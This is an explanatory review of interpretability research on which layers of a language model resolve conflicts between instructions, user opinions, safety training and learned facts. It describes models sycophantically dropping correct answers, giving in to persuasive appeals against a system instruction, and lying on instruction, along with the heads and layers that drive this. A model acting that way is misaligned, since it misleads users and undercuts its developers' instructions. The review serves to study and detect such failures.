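# Where in a language model's layers conflicts between instructions and other objectives are resolved

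## What a layer does, and what it means to resolve a conflict at some depth

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by passing a prompt through a stack of layers and then producing a probability for every word that could come next. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that interpretability researchers often study, has 32 layers. Prompts often favour two incompatible continuations at once. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, want to know where in the stack one side of such a conflict prevails. It could happen near the end, or earlier, while the network is still gathering information from the prompt, or at no particular place. This matters in practice because anyone who wants to monitor a model or edit its behaviour from the inside has to pick a layer.

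### Four kinds of conflict

A company that builds a product on a language model usually places its own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's messages. If the system prompt reads "Reply only in French" and the user writes "In English, please: when did the Second World War end?", no reply can satisfy both. Developers train models to resolve such conflicts by following an instruction hierarchy, in which system or developer instructions outrank the user's.

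A user can also be wrong about a fact. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a model a four-choice science question whose right answer is (D), helium, and add the remark "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is hydrogen. A model that picks (D) without the remark and (B) with it shows sycophantic agreement, because it abandons a correct answer to match the user's wrong one. The test without the remark is needed because a model that gets the question wrong on its own has no correct answer to abandon. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, use nearly the same wording ("I believe the right answer is B"), but their sycophancy rate counts every answer that matches the user's wrong one.

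A harmful request, such as "Write a text message that gets my grandmother to send me her bank password," creates a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. Researchers often pair a request like this with a harmless one on the same topic, such as asking for a message that reminds the grandmother never to share her password, so that a difference inside the network reflects the harm and not the subject of banking. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, use such pairs in English and five Indian languages.

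The last conflict is between an instruction to lie and what the network has learned, as in "Answer with a lie: what is the capital of France?" The instruction rules out the answer that training favours, though the request is harmless and the user asserts nothing false. Lying on instruction is closely related to sycophancy, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes both to one shared circuit.

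### How a layer changes the running vector

The network first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. From then on every token position has a running vector of its own, and each layer changes that vector by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, puts two kinds of component in each layer: a set of attention heads, which work side by side, and then an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). At any one position the layer computes

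vector after attention = vector coming in + sum of the heads' outputs

vector going out = vector after attention + output of the MLP

The two lines leave out a rescaling step called normalisation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes the same simplification. Applied to every layer in turn, the two lines imply that the final vector at a position is the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added at that position.

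Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a signal that layer 5 writes stays available to layer 25 unless a layer in between actively cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. In a conflict, a user's opinion could therefore enter the stream early but affect the answer only in much later layers.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. A model gives (B) a higher probability than (D) exactly when the logit of "B" exceeds the logit of "D", which is why many measurements in this field are differences between two logits.

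The first word of the answer comes from the vector at the final prompt token, which is the last position of the input. In a chat model, that position usually holds a formatting marker that opens the assistant's turn. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, calls it the decision site when he studies refusal. Chen and colleagues instead end their prompts with the half-finished reply "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be the answer letter. In both cases, the things in conflict (the order to write French, the user's remark, the mention of a bank password) are at earlier positions, and their influence has to reach the last one.

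Only attention heads can carry it there, because an MLP transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. A head does two jobs. It scores the current position against itself and every earlier position, using the running vectors at both, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights settle where the head looks. It also takes a transformed version of the vector at each of those positions, and this transformation settles what the head copies. Its output at position i is

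output at i = sum over positions j of (weight from i to j) × (vector at j, transformed by the head's copying matrix)

An attention head uses one set of matrices to determine which positions it reads from, called the QK circuit (for query and key), and another to determine what it copies from them, called the OV circuit (for output and value). Elhage and colleagues stress that researchers can analyse the two separately.

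A user's opinion can alter an answer by two routes. A head may copy the opinion itself to the final token. Or something already written at the final token may change a later head's attention scores, so that the head attends to the hydrogen option instead of the helium option and copies from there. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe this kind of dependence as composition, in which the output of one head feeds into the query of another and so determines where it attends.

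Researchers often picture the MLP as a memory with keys and values, in which certain patterns in the incoming vector activate certain neurons and each active neuron adds its own stored vector to the stream. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few. Sarvam-30B, the multilingual model that Kompella and Mahajan examine, has 128 experts in nearly every layer and uses six of them for each token.

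### Counting depth

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, Sarvam-30B has 19, and GPT-3 had 96, so a layer number alone is hard to compare across models. This section therefore uses relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 11 has a relative depth of 0.34 in Llama and 0.58 in Sarvam. Here, "early" means a relative depth below one third, "late" means above two thirds, and "middle" means anything in between. In a 32-layer model, the middle layers are 11 to 21.

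Papers differ in whether they number layers from 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues number Llama's layers from 0 to 31, and Kompella and Mahajan number Sarvam's from 0 to 18, while van Duijn and colleagues start from 1. The survey by Zhang and colleagues uses both conventions in one caption, where "L15H0" refers to a head in the fifteenth layer and "MLP12" to the MLP in the thirteenth. Confusing the two conventions shifts relative depth by 0.03 in a 32-layer model and 0.05 in a 19-layer one. This error is small enough to ignore when a claim is only about "middle" or "late" layers, but not when two events are a layer or two apart.

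Adjectives for depth, such as "early", cause more confusion than layer numbers. For example, Chen and colleagues call every head in layers 0 to 16 of Llama "early", though that range covers half the network and a good part of the middle band.

### Four events inside one decision

"Resolved at layer 18" sounds like a single fact. At least four different things could have happened there.

The network may have detected the conflict, or some feature of it, meaning that its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) differ depending on whether, say, a request is harmful. This can happen at the token positions of the request itself, long before the information reaches the final prompt token. Detection alone does not determine the response, since a network may encode that a request is harmful and still answer it.

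Registration is the step at which information about one side of a conflict reaches the position that will produce the answer. Chen and colleagues introduced the term for user opinions. They suggest that this information may be only a reference to the user's preferred option, which later layers then act on.

In output writing, the winning answer takes a form that directly raises the probability of its words. In the helium example, the vector at the final token now has a component along the direction that the unembedding matrix associates with "B". For a refusal, the words would be an opening such as "I'm sorry". Chen and colleagues call this step answer retrieval. They distinguish it from registration because one can read the answer from the stream with the model's own output matrix only after retrieval.

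Commitment, the hardest of the four to pin down, is the depth after which restoring the losing side's signal no longer changes the outcome. If strengthening the evidence for helium at layer 10 restored the answer (D), but doing the same at layer 20 did not, the model would have committed somewhere between those layers. Because the definition depends on what would happen under an intervention, nobody can establish commitment just by observing a run.

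Other authors use the word for things one can watch. For *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, it is the earliest layer from which the predicted class stays the same all the way to the end:

depth of commitment = the smallest layer ℓ such that the prediction at every layer k ≥ ℓ equals the final prediction

One can compute this only after the run has finished, and the model's confidence may keep changing after that layer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) tracks a commitment ratio across layers, which is in effect the correct word's share of the combined probability of the correct and incorrect words. A ratio of 0.5 is an even split, and a ratio of 0.08 means the wrong word is about eleven and a half times as probable as the right one. Kompella and Mahajan stay closer to the interventional sense, because they place the decision at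 the depth where adding a harm signal stops producing refusals. The interventional sense is more useful for anyone who wants to change an outcome, and it is what commitment means here.

The four events can occur in different orders, though some orders are impossible. The user's opinion must reach the final token before the model can write out an answer that depends on it. But the model can follow an opinion without ever detecting that the opinion conflicts with anything.

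Two researchers can measure the same conflict correctly and report that it resolves at different depths. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, heads bring the user's preference for (B) to the final token at layer 12, restoring the evidence for helium no longer changes the answer after layer 18, and the probability of "B" starts to climb at layer 23. One researcher might use layer 12 and report that the conflict resolves in the middle of the network, at a relative depth of 0.38, while another uses layer 23 and reports that it resolves late, at 0.72. Reblitz-Richardson advises stating the depth of any finding about what a decision depends on relative to the layer where the model commits, because a measurement past that layer may pick up only the effects of the decision.

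### The tools

Some of the tools only read activations, and others change them. None tracks all four events, which is one reason different tools can give different depths for the same decision.

The logit lens takes the running vector after some middle layer, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it as though it had come from the last layer, and shows which words it favours. Researchers usually narrow the result to the answers that matter. Chen and colleagues compute probabilities over the four letters only, so that 0.25 means no preference. Wang and colleagues define a decision score for each option at each layer:

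decision score of x = (logit of x − lowest of the four logits) / (highest of the four logits − lowest)

The leading option scores 1 and the weakest scores 0, whatever the size of the gap between them. A variant called the tuned lens uses a small trained translation for each layer, so that vectors from earlier layers become readable too.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from one layer. A researcher collects activation vectors from many prompts, labels each one (harmful or harmless, for instance), and fits a weighted sum of the vector's entries that predicts the label, without changing the model. High accuracy at layer 9 means that the property is available there in a simple form. Often it is enough to subtract the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones. This difference is a direction in activation space, the harm direction.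 Subtracting the average over answered requests from the average over refused ones gives the refusal direction. Kompella and Mahajan compute the two independently, the harm direction at the positions of the input and the refusal direction at the position where the verdict appears.

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output by replacing it with the same activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second, where it favours "Rome". The researcher then reruns the second prompt, overwriting one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information about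 which landmark the prompt names.

The two prompts determine what the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the Colosseum sentence. Patching in activations from an Italian version shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, while patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre shows where it handles the landmark. For sycophancy, the natural pair is the same question with and without the user's remark, because nothing else changes. The run that supplies activations is called the source, and the run that receives them is called the target.

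To compare layers and models, researchers put the effect on a common scale. They take the logit of the source run's answer minus the logit of the target run's answer, measure this difference in all three runs, and compute

normalised effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Suppose the logit of "D" minus the logit of "B" is 4 in the run without the remark and −2 in the run with it. After a patch at layer 14, the difference is 1. The effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)), or 0.5, so the patch has undone half of the change the remark caused. A value of 0 means no restoration and 1 means full restoration. Values can fall outside that range, for example when a patch pushes the answer further towards the user's choice.

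A researcher may patch a single head, a single MLP, or the whole running vector at one position. Patching the whole vector at the final prompt token fixes both ends of the curve in advance. A patch before the first layer changes nothing, because both prompts end in the same token, and a patch after the last layer fully reproduces the source run's answer. The depth at which the curve moves away from 0 is informative, because from there on the final position holds something that affects the outcome. A test for commitment has to restore something narrower, such as the signal for helium alone.

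The direction of the patch also matters. Patching activations from a run with the desired behaviour into a run without it shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these two tests are not equivalent. If a behaviour requires two components together, restoring only one won't bring it back, but damaging either one will break it.

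Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or replacing that output with its average over many prompts. Researchers also damp components by multiplying their output by a factor such as one half. If ablating certain heads eliminates sycophantic answers but leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, those heads were doing something specific to the user's opinion.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the running vector while the model runs:

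new vector = old vector + strength × direction

The direction often comes from the difference of averages described above. The experimenter sets the strength and can add the direction in a single pass through the network or again for every new token the model generates, and Kompella and Mahajan do both.

Logit attribution measures how much each component directly contributes to a word's logit. The final vector is the sum of the components' additions to the stream, so multiplying one component's addition by the unembedding matrix gives its share of the logit. Shares can be negative, and one component may push towards a refusal while another pushes against it. The method leaves out effects that pass through later layers. To estimate those, some researchers also multiply each activation by the gradient of the outcome, which is the outcome's sensitivity to small changes in that activation.

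### Three views

In Wang and colleagues' account of sycophancy, the earlier layers process a question in much the same way with or without the user's opinion, and a preference for one answer emerges only in later layers. Chen and colleagues place the cause earlier, in attention heads that bring information from one side of the conflict to the final prompt token and so bias the later heads that retrieve the answer. A third view, based mainly on work about refusal, is that the outcome takes shape over many layers rather than in a single layer or small set of heads, with detection, commitment and output writing at different depths.

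## The view that the conflict is decided in late layers

The late-layer view grew out of research on misleading examples. A few-shot prompt shows a language model several solved examples of a task and then asks it to solve one more. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used examples with consistently wrong answers. In a film-review task, for instance, every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". To label the last review correctly, the model has to rely on what the words mean instead of continuing the pattern.

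They tested eleven models on fourteen text-classification datasets. GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 false examples in the prompt than with 40 true ones. On tasks with three or more labels, it increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples had taught, so it was copying the examples and not just guessing.

### Where the false label takes over

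Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read an answer from every layer. In the earlier layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. Past a certain depth, which they call the critical layer (layers 13 to 14 in GPT-J), true examples kept improving the answers and false ones made them worse. Stopping the network early could therefore give more accurate answers than running all of it, an effect they call overthinking. GPT-J's answers at layer 16 were more accurate than its final answers on every dataset but one, and Llama 2 7B's answers at layer 19 of 32 were more accurate than its final answers on all fourteen.

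Given false examples, the intact GPT-J model scored 37.4%. Its score rose to 47.7% when all layers after layer 16 were switched off, and to 47.6% when only the attention heads in those layers were switched off. Switching off only their MLPs left it at 38.0%. Nearly all of the harm from the late layers therefore came through their attention heads, which can attend to the false labels.

Some of these heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current input, and raise the probability of those labels. Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads. They picked out five in GPT-J using a toy task (sorting words such as "beet" into plants, sports and animals) and set their outputs to zero on the fourteen real datasets. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples on average, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were true. Removing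 five random heads barely reduced the gap.

That is good causal evidence that late heads contribute, but the five heads account for well under half of the gap. The result also varies by model. In GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers, removing the late heads, the late MLPs or both changed accuracy by less than one point. Some of the late decline may also be unrelated to conflict, because stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were true.

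Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found overthinking in newer Llama models and used it to build a safeguard. Their system answers from the first layer whose confidence passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it discards the examples and answers from the question alone. They had to forbid exits in the first half of the network because early layers are often confident but wrong. So if the model has a correct answer before the context corrupts it, that answer first appears in the middle layers.

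In most of these tasks the model could rely on what it had learned in training. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026), models instead had to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation to apply, from a handful of examples, one of which followed a different rule. Linear probes could read both rules from the early-to-middle layers, but the logit lens showed confidence in either rule only in late layers. Some attention heads in late layers lowered support for the correct rule, and switching off five of them improved the smallest model's accuracy by a relative 10.3%. In a larger model, Qwen3 4B, the gain was only about 2%.

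Switching off a different group of heads, in the early-to-middle layers, helped about as much (up to 11.1%). These heads attend heavily to particular positions in the list of examples, and their outputs change sharply when the example there is false. In Qwen3 4B, switching them off also weakened the late heads' pull towards the wrong rule. Confidence may form in the late layers, but what those layers do depends on the information earlier heads take from the examples.

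### A user's opinion instead of false examples

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to study sycophancy. They gave seven models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. For each question, they picked one of the three wrong options at random and presented it as the user's belief. The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

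The wording of the opinion mattered more than the user's credentials. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4% in any model, while attributing the belief to someone else ("they believe" instead of "I believe") lowered it by 13.6% on average. Wang and colleagues argue that expertise has little effect because models do not encode it. Their evidence is that the activations for the three levels of expertise overlap at layer 32 of Llama. But layer 32 is the last layer, so this comparison would miss expertise that a model represented at, say, layer 10 but did not use.

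To locate the shift towards the user's answer, they computed the decision score for the correct option and for the user's option at every layer, with and without the user's opinion. In layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion made almost no difference and neither option had a strong lead. The scores diverged around layers 16 to 19. The correct answer pulled ahead when the opinion was absent, but when it was present the user's answer did, and it dominated by about layer 19. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar turning point at layer 22 of 28.

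Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with a different set of questions. The lens favours no option until layer 16, then moves sharply towards the user's option. They list Joswin and colleagues' 2026 study of authority and sycophancy among earlier studies with the same result.

Considerable evidence supports the late-layer view. False examples and false opinions both leave lens readings of the first layers almost unchanged, and both produce a split at a fairly consistent depth. For false examples, the evidence is also causal, since removing late attention heads or stopping the network early recovers correct answers.

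### Override or prevention

Wang and colleagues describe their result as an override of learned knowledge in deeper layers. An override ordinarily requires a correct answer to form first and be displaced later, but in their curves Llama does not develop a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer when the opinion is present. They acknowledge this in the body of the paper, where they write that opinion cues "prevent the emergence of fact-based preferences".

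If a correct answer is present at layer 15 and gone at layer 25, something between those layers removed it. But if the answer never forms, the cause could lie anywhere before the layer where it would have formed. For example, an opinion that reached the final token at layer 12 and redirected the layer-17 heads that fetch the answer would produce the same curves that Wang and colleagues report.

A preference for the correct answer may have formed in a way that the logit lens can't detect, and the decision score can't rule this out. But an early preference for the user's answer could have gone undetected for the same reason, so this possibility doesn't make the inference sound.

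*TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for correcting false answers with evidence from earlier layers, reports clearer cases of override. It follows fifteen models on a question that invites an astrological stereotype. In all fifteen, the truthful reply, which rejects the question's premise, gains support at some earlier layer, but the final layer reverts to a false reply. In some models the truthful reply stays above 80% probability across a wide range of middle layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, it peaks at layer 3, which is hard to treat as a considered answer given what Wynn and colleagues found about early layers. These results also come from a single question.

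Late layers can also override a correct signal when the context is not misleading. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes can read the correct count from the middle of the network, but the last two layers lower its probability, and the final MLP alone removes about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability. The suppression comes mainly from an MLP, whereas in GPT-J the damage came from attention heads, so the two findings do not suggest a common late mechanism.

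### The divergence peak and the patch at layer 32

Wang and colleagues support their account with two further measurements. The first compares the whole distribution over next words, as read by the logit lens, with and without the opinion. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

divergence at a layer = sum over words of P(word) × log (P(word) / Q(word))

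P comes from the run without the opinion and Q from the run with it. The divergence stays close to zero through the early and middle layers and rises steeply in the last ones. Because the rise comes after the turning point at layer 19, the paper proposes two stages, in which the model's preference shifts first and its internal representation changes more deeply afterwards.

The paper gives two depths for the peak of this curve in Llama 3.1 8B. It reports a peak at around layer 23 when introducing the measurement, but in the passage on patching it defines the critical layer as the one where the divergence peaks and gives layer 32. Either figure fits the claim that the divergence comes after the preference shift. But both are weak evidence for a deeper change in representation, because the divergence is computed from the lens's output and so reflects only differences that the unembedding matrix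 can turn into words. Two runs could differ a great deal at layer 12 and still show a divergence near zero.

The choice between layers 23 and 32 matters much more for the second measurement, activation patching. Wang and colleagues copied the activation at the critical layer from a run without the opinion into a run with the opinion, and then did the reverse. In Llama, the first swap reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the second raised it to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

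They made the swap in Llama at the last layer, where a patch carries over the source run's answer regardless of where in the network it was determined. The 47% rate fits this explanation, because Llama agrees with 46% to 49% of wrong opinions when the user states a level of expertise, and copying the answers from the opinion runs would give about the same rate. In Qwen they patched layer 27 of 28, which is hardly more informative.

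Patching at layer 23 would have been more informative, and patching at each layer in turn to find the depth at which it starts to work would have been more informative still.

### Pressure from several agents

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) carried out such a sweep in *Not Just RLHF*, a study of systems in which several language models exchange answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from the humanities part of MMLU, each with replies from three other models that all argue for the same wrong option. Each message ends by stating that all three agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo kept only the 400 questions on which Llama gives the correct option a probability above 0.8 when it doesn't see the replies.

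The paper's main outcome measure, the yield, is the share of questions on which the activation at layer 25 lies closer to the average activation for the wrong option than to the average for the correct one. It does not depend on the model's written answers. The onset layer is the first at which the logit lens favours the wrong option by more than 0.03 and continues to do so for at least three layers.

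| How the wrong answer reaches Llama | Yield | Onset layer | Accuracy of a probe for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a simulated tool, weak arguments | 99.8% | 14 | 0.5% |
| Output of a simulated tool, persuasive arguments | 98.0% | 16 | 0.8% |
| Llama's own earlier turns, persuasive arguments | 97.8% | 17 | 1.5% |
| Three named models quoted by the user, persuasive arguments | 75.8% | 17 | 18.8% |
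| One insistent user, no other models | 44.0% | none | 35.5% |
| Three named models quoted by the user, weak arguments | 30.3% | none | 53.0% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained the probe in the last column on runs without pressure, then applied it to the final layer of the runs with pressure. An accuracy far below 25%, the rate for guessing, means that the activations now point towards a wrong option, because confusion alone would only lower accuracy to chance.

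Stronger pressure tends to come with an earlier onset, but this does not show that it acts at an earlier layer. When most questions flip, the average gap between the two options reaches 0.03 quickly. When few do, it may reach 0.03 only near the end or never. For the insistent user, the main results list no onset, but an appendix gives layer 27 on humanities questions and layer 16 on calculation-heavy science questions, where the same kind of message has a yield of 65.5%. On a sample of those science questions, patching put 90% of the recovery within layers 14 to 18. An onset at layer 27 could therefore reflect weak pressure that acts at the same depth as strong pressure.

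The sweep provides more direct evidence. In the condition with three named models, the pressure lowers the average probability of the correct option by 0.764. Kumarappan and Mujoo copied the activation from the run without pressure into the run with it, one layer at a time. The patch recovered none of the drop at layers 10 to 12, 0.289 at layer 14, 0.668 at layer 16, and 96.8% of the drop at any layer from 18 onwards.

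The patch already works at layer 18. The other models' arguments remain in the prompt, and heads in the last fourteen layers can still attend to them, but the wrong answer does not return. This is hard to reconcile with the conflict being decided in the last third of the network, at least for this model and this kind of pressure.

Patching attention and MLP outputs separately showed that the effect comes from attention. At layer 17, restoring the attention output recovered 0.547, while restoring the MLP output changed the result by −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. MLPs had no measurable effect at any layer from 14 to 18. Mistral 7B showed the same rise over the same layers and the same division between attention and MLPs. In Gemma 2 9B, the lens shows a much earlier onset, at layer 10 of 42, but Kumarappan and Mujoo report no patching to confirm this.

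They also tested whether the pressure works mainly by strengthening or weakening features inside the network. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to represent an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. On 50 questions, they reset the 100 features at layer 19 that the pressure had changed most, which cut the probability of the wrong option by 21.9 points. Resetting only the weakened features cut it by 15.6 points, and resetting only the strengthened ones cut it by 2.3. The pressure therefore seems to work mostly by suppressing features that are normally active when Llama reasons about the question, which fits prevention better than a late override. However, the reset did little to restore the correct answer, whose probability rose by only 3.5 points. Most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong options.

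The paper's title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage that many researchers blame for sycophancy because it rewards answers that people like. But in ten of twelve comparisons, base models, which have not had RLHF, gave in at least as often as their counterparts that had. In Llama, the onset was also almost the same, at layers 17 to 18 before RLHF and layer 17 after it. Halawi and colleagues likewise found overthinking in models with and without instruction tuning. The depth of the split seems to come from pretraining.

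### Most of the reported depths lie near the middle

The patching window that Kumarappan and Mujoo report at layers 14 to 18 is closer to the late shift that Wang and colleagues describe than Kumarappan and Mujoo's contrast between the two suggests. The window spans relative depths of 0.44 to 0.56. In Llama 3.1 8B, the decision scores start to separate at layer 16 and reach their turning point at layer 19, a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.59. Of the models that Halawi and colleagues tested, GPT-J has its critical layers at about 0.5, and Pythia 6.9B has its critical layer much earlier, at layer 9 of 32 (0.28).

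The turning point in Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.79 of the model's depth, falls in the last third of the layers, as do the most influential late heads that Jiao and colleagues found in Qwen3 4B. For most of the other models, though, "late" has meant little more than "after the first few layers" or "in the second half".

Research on instructed lying has the same problem. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), models judge statements as true or false under different instructions, including instructions to deceive. A linear probe predicts the instructed output most accurately at about layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B, no more than halfway through either model. The paper infers that lying comes from a late change in which word the model selects, but acknowledges that probes cannot prove this. The same result could just as well mean that the model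 determines its output by the middle layers and uses the remaining layers to put it into words.

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that an opinion starts to affect Llama even earlier than the lens suggests. When they patched the final position layer by layer, the correct answer began to return from about layer 12, about five layers before the lens showed any preference. They trace this early effect to a small set of opinion heads.

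## The view that attention heads settle the conflict earlier, by choosing what to read

A model can give a wrong answer because one of its attention heads copied from the wrong place. If so, the late rise of the wrong answer that Wang and colleagues observed results from an earlier step, in which something redirected the head. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced this step for persuasive arguments, and Chen and colleagues traced it for plainly stated opinions. Both groups intervened on individual heads, which gives finer detail than patching whole layers.

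### A single head with a large effect

Sun and colleagues used 489 factual questions with four options each. Each question had nine short appeals for one particular wrong option, of which three were logical, three emotional and three based on someone's credibility. The appeal comes before the list of options. In the control version, the user instead says they have no preferred answer. The system message in both versions tells the model to put factual accuracy above agreeing with the user, so a model that gives in to an appeal also violates a system instruction.

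For questions that a model answered correctly in the control version, appeals produced a wrong answer 34% of the time in Gemma 3 12B, 47% in Llama 3 8B, 54% in Qwen3 4B and 63% in OLMo 2 7B.

To find the components responsible, Sun and colleagues took cases in which the appeal had clearly switched the model to the option it supported. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output from the control run. In Llama 3 8B, restoring head 24 in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average. Restoring the next most influential head, in layer 30, raised it by 12.00 points, and the MLPs had much smaller effects than head 24.

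The other models also depend heavily on one or two heads. Restoring a single head added 65.72 points in Gemma 3 (layer 29 of 48) and 36.42 points in OLMo 2 (layer 18 of 32). Qwen3 has two such heads in layer 24 of 36. Restoring them separately added 28 and 36 points, but restoring both added about 80, which suggests that each can partly make up for the other.

Sun and colleagues call these components decision heads, and Chen and colleagues call a similar group answer retrieval heads. "Answer-selecting heads" is a safer name for both, because they select an answer rather than work it out. From the final prompt token, they attend mainly to the line break at the end of each option. The option tokens already carry a code for which option they belong to, and the heads copy this code to the final token almost unchanged. Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) had described select-and-copy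 heads in multiple-choice answering in *Listening to the Wise Few*.

The copied code is easy to see in the head's output. Across many prompts, the outputs of Llama's head fall into four clusters, one per option, at the corners of a triangular pyramid. A successful appeal moves the output from the correct option's corner to that of the option the appeal favours, while a failed one leaves the output where it was.

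If the head only copies, an appeal can change the answer by changing where the head attends. Sun and colleagues tested this by restoring only the head's attention weights over the list of options, while leaving the vectors it copies as they were in the persuaded run. In Llama, this raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.10 points, compared with 47.28 points when they restored the head's full output. Redirected attention therefore accounts for about 89% of this head's contribution to the change in Llama. The share is 87% in Gemma 3, 74% in OLMo 2 and between 70% and 78% for the two heads in Qwen3. The remainder could come from changes in the copied vectors or from attention to other parts of the prompt.

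### What determines where the head attends

The score that a head gives a position compares many properties of the final token with many properties of that position. Sun and colleagues looked for a much simpler formula that gives nearly the same scores:

score of position j ≈ (u_q · r_q) × c × (u_k · r_j)

Here r_q is the running vector at the final prompt token and r_j is the running vector at position j, both taken just before the head's layer. The directions u_q and u_k are fixed for each head, and c is a constant that follows from the head's weights (u_q multiplied by the head's QK matrix and then by u_k). Mathematicians call such an approximation rank-one, because it keeps only one property of each position. In words:

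attention score ≈ how strongly the final token calls for an answer × a constant × how strongly position j is marked for selection

The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product was positive in all the prompts tested. They affect only how concentrated attention is on the leading option. Only the last factor, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature, can change which option leads.

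The formula works well for identifying the position a head attends to most. In Llama, on questions not used to fit the formula, the position it ranks first receives on average only 0.6 percentage points less attention than the position that actually receives the most. In Gemma 3, the gap is 6.8 points.

Changing the feature also changes the model's answers. Sun and colleagues raised it on each of the four options in turn, so the model would pick the raised option 25% of the time if the intervention had no effect. Raising the feature by eight standard deviations increased this rate to 56% in Llama and 90% in Qwen3. The rate stayed at about 25% when they made the same kind of push in random directions, or added the feature to the copied vectors instead of the attention scores. Because eight standard deviations is a very large push, the experiment shows that the feature can determine the answer,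 but is weaker evidence of how much of an ordinary appeal's influence passes through it.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, features that stand for "correct answer" are active on the tokens of the right option and draw the attention of a fairly small group of heads. Weakening those features on the right option and strengthening them on a wrong one changed the answer. The prompt contained no persuasion, so the result supports the account of how the model selects an option, but not the account of how an appeal interferes with that selection.

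### From the appeal to the option tokens

Something must change the routing feature before the answer-selecting head reads it. To find out what, Sun and colleagues removed from each appeal the name of the option it supported. For instance, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator", but Columbus stayed in the list of options. They kept only the rewrites with which the model answered correctly again.

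The researchers then swapped the attention outputs at the option tokens between the two versions, one layer at a time. The swaps with the largest effects on the answer also shifted the routing feature, and most were several layers before the answer-selecting head. Swaps in the layers immediately before it had much smaller effects. When the researchers held the answer-selecting heads' attention fixed during a swap, most of the swap's effect on the answer disappeared. Copying only these heads' attention patterns from a swapped run into a fresh run reproduced much of the effect.

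Heads in shallower layers read the appeal and change the routing feature on the option tokens. This change makes the answer-selecting head attend to the wrong option, which it then copies to the final token.

The first step is the least precisely located. Sun and colleagues picked eight influential shallower heads in each model and transplanted their outputs together. Transplanting from the named appeal to the anonymous one closed 72% of the gap in the correct answer's probability in Llama, but only 32% in Qwen3 and 12% in Gemma 3. In the other direction, the figures were 46%, 26% and 63%. The heads do attend disproportionately to names, which make up 5.5% of the tokens in the appeals but receive 28.6% of the attention that these heads direct to the appeal from the favoured option's text.

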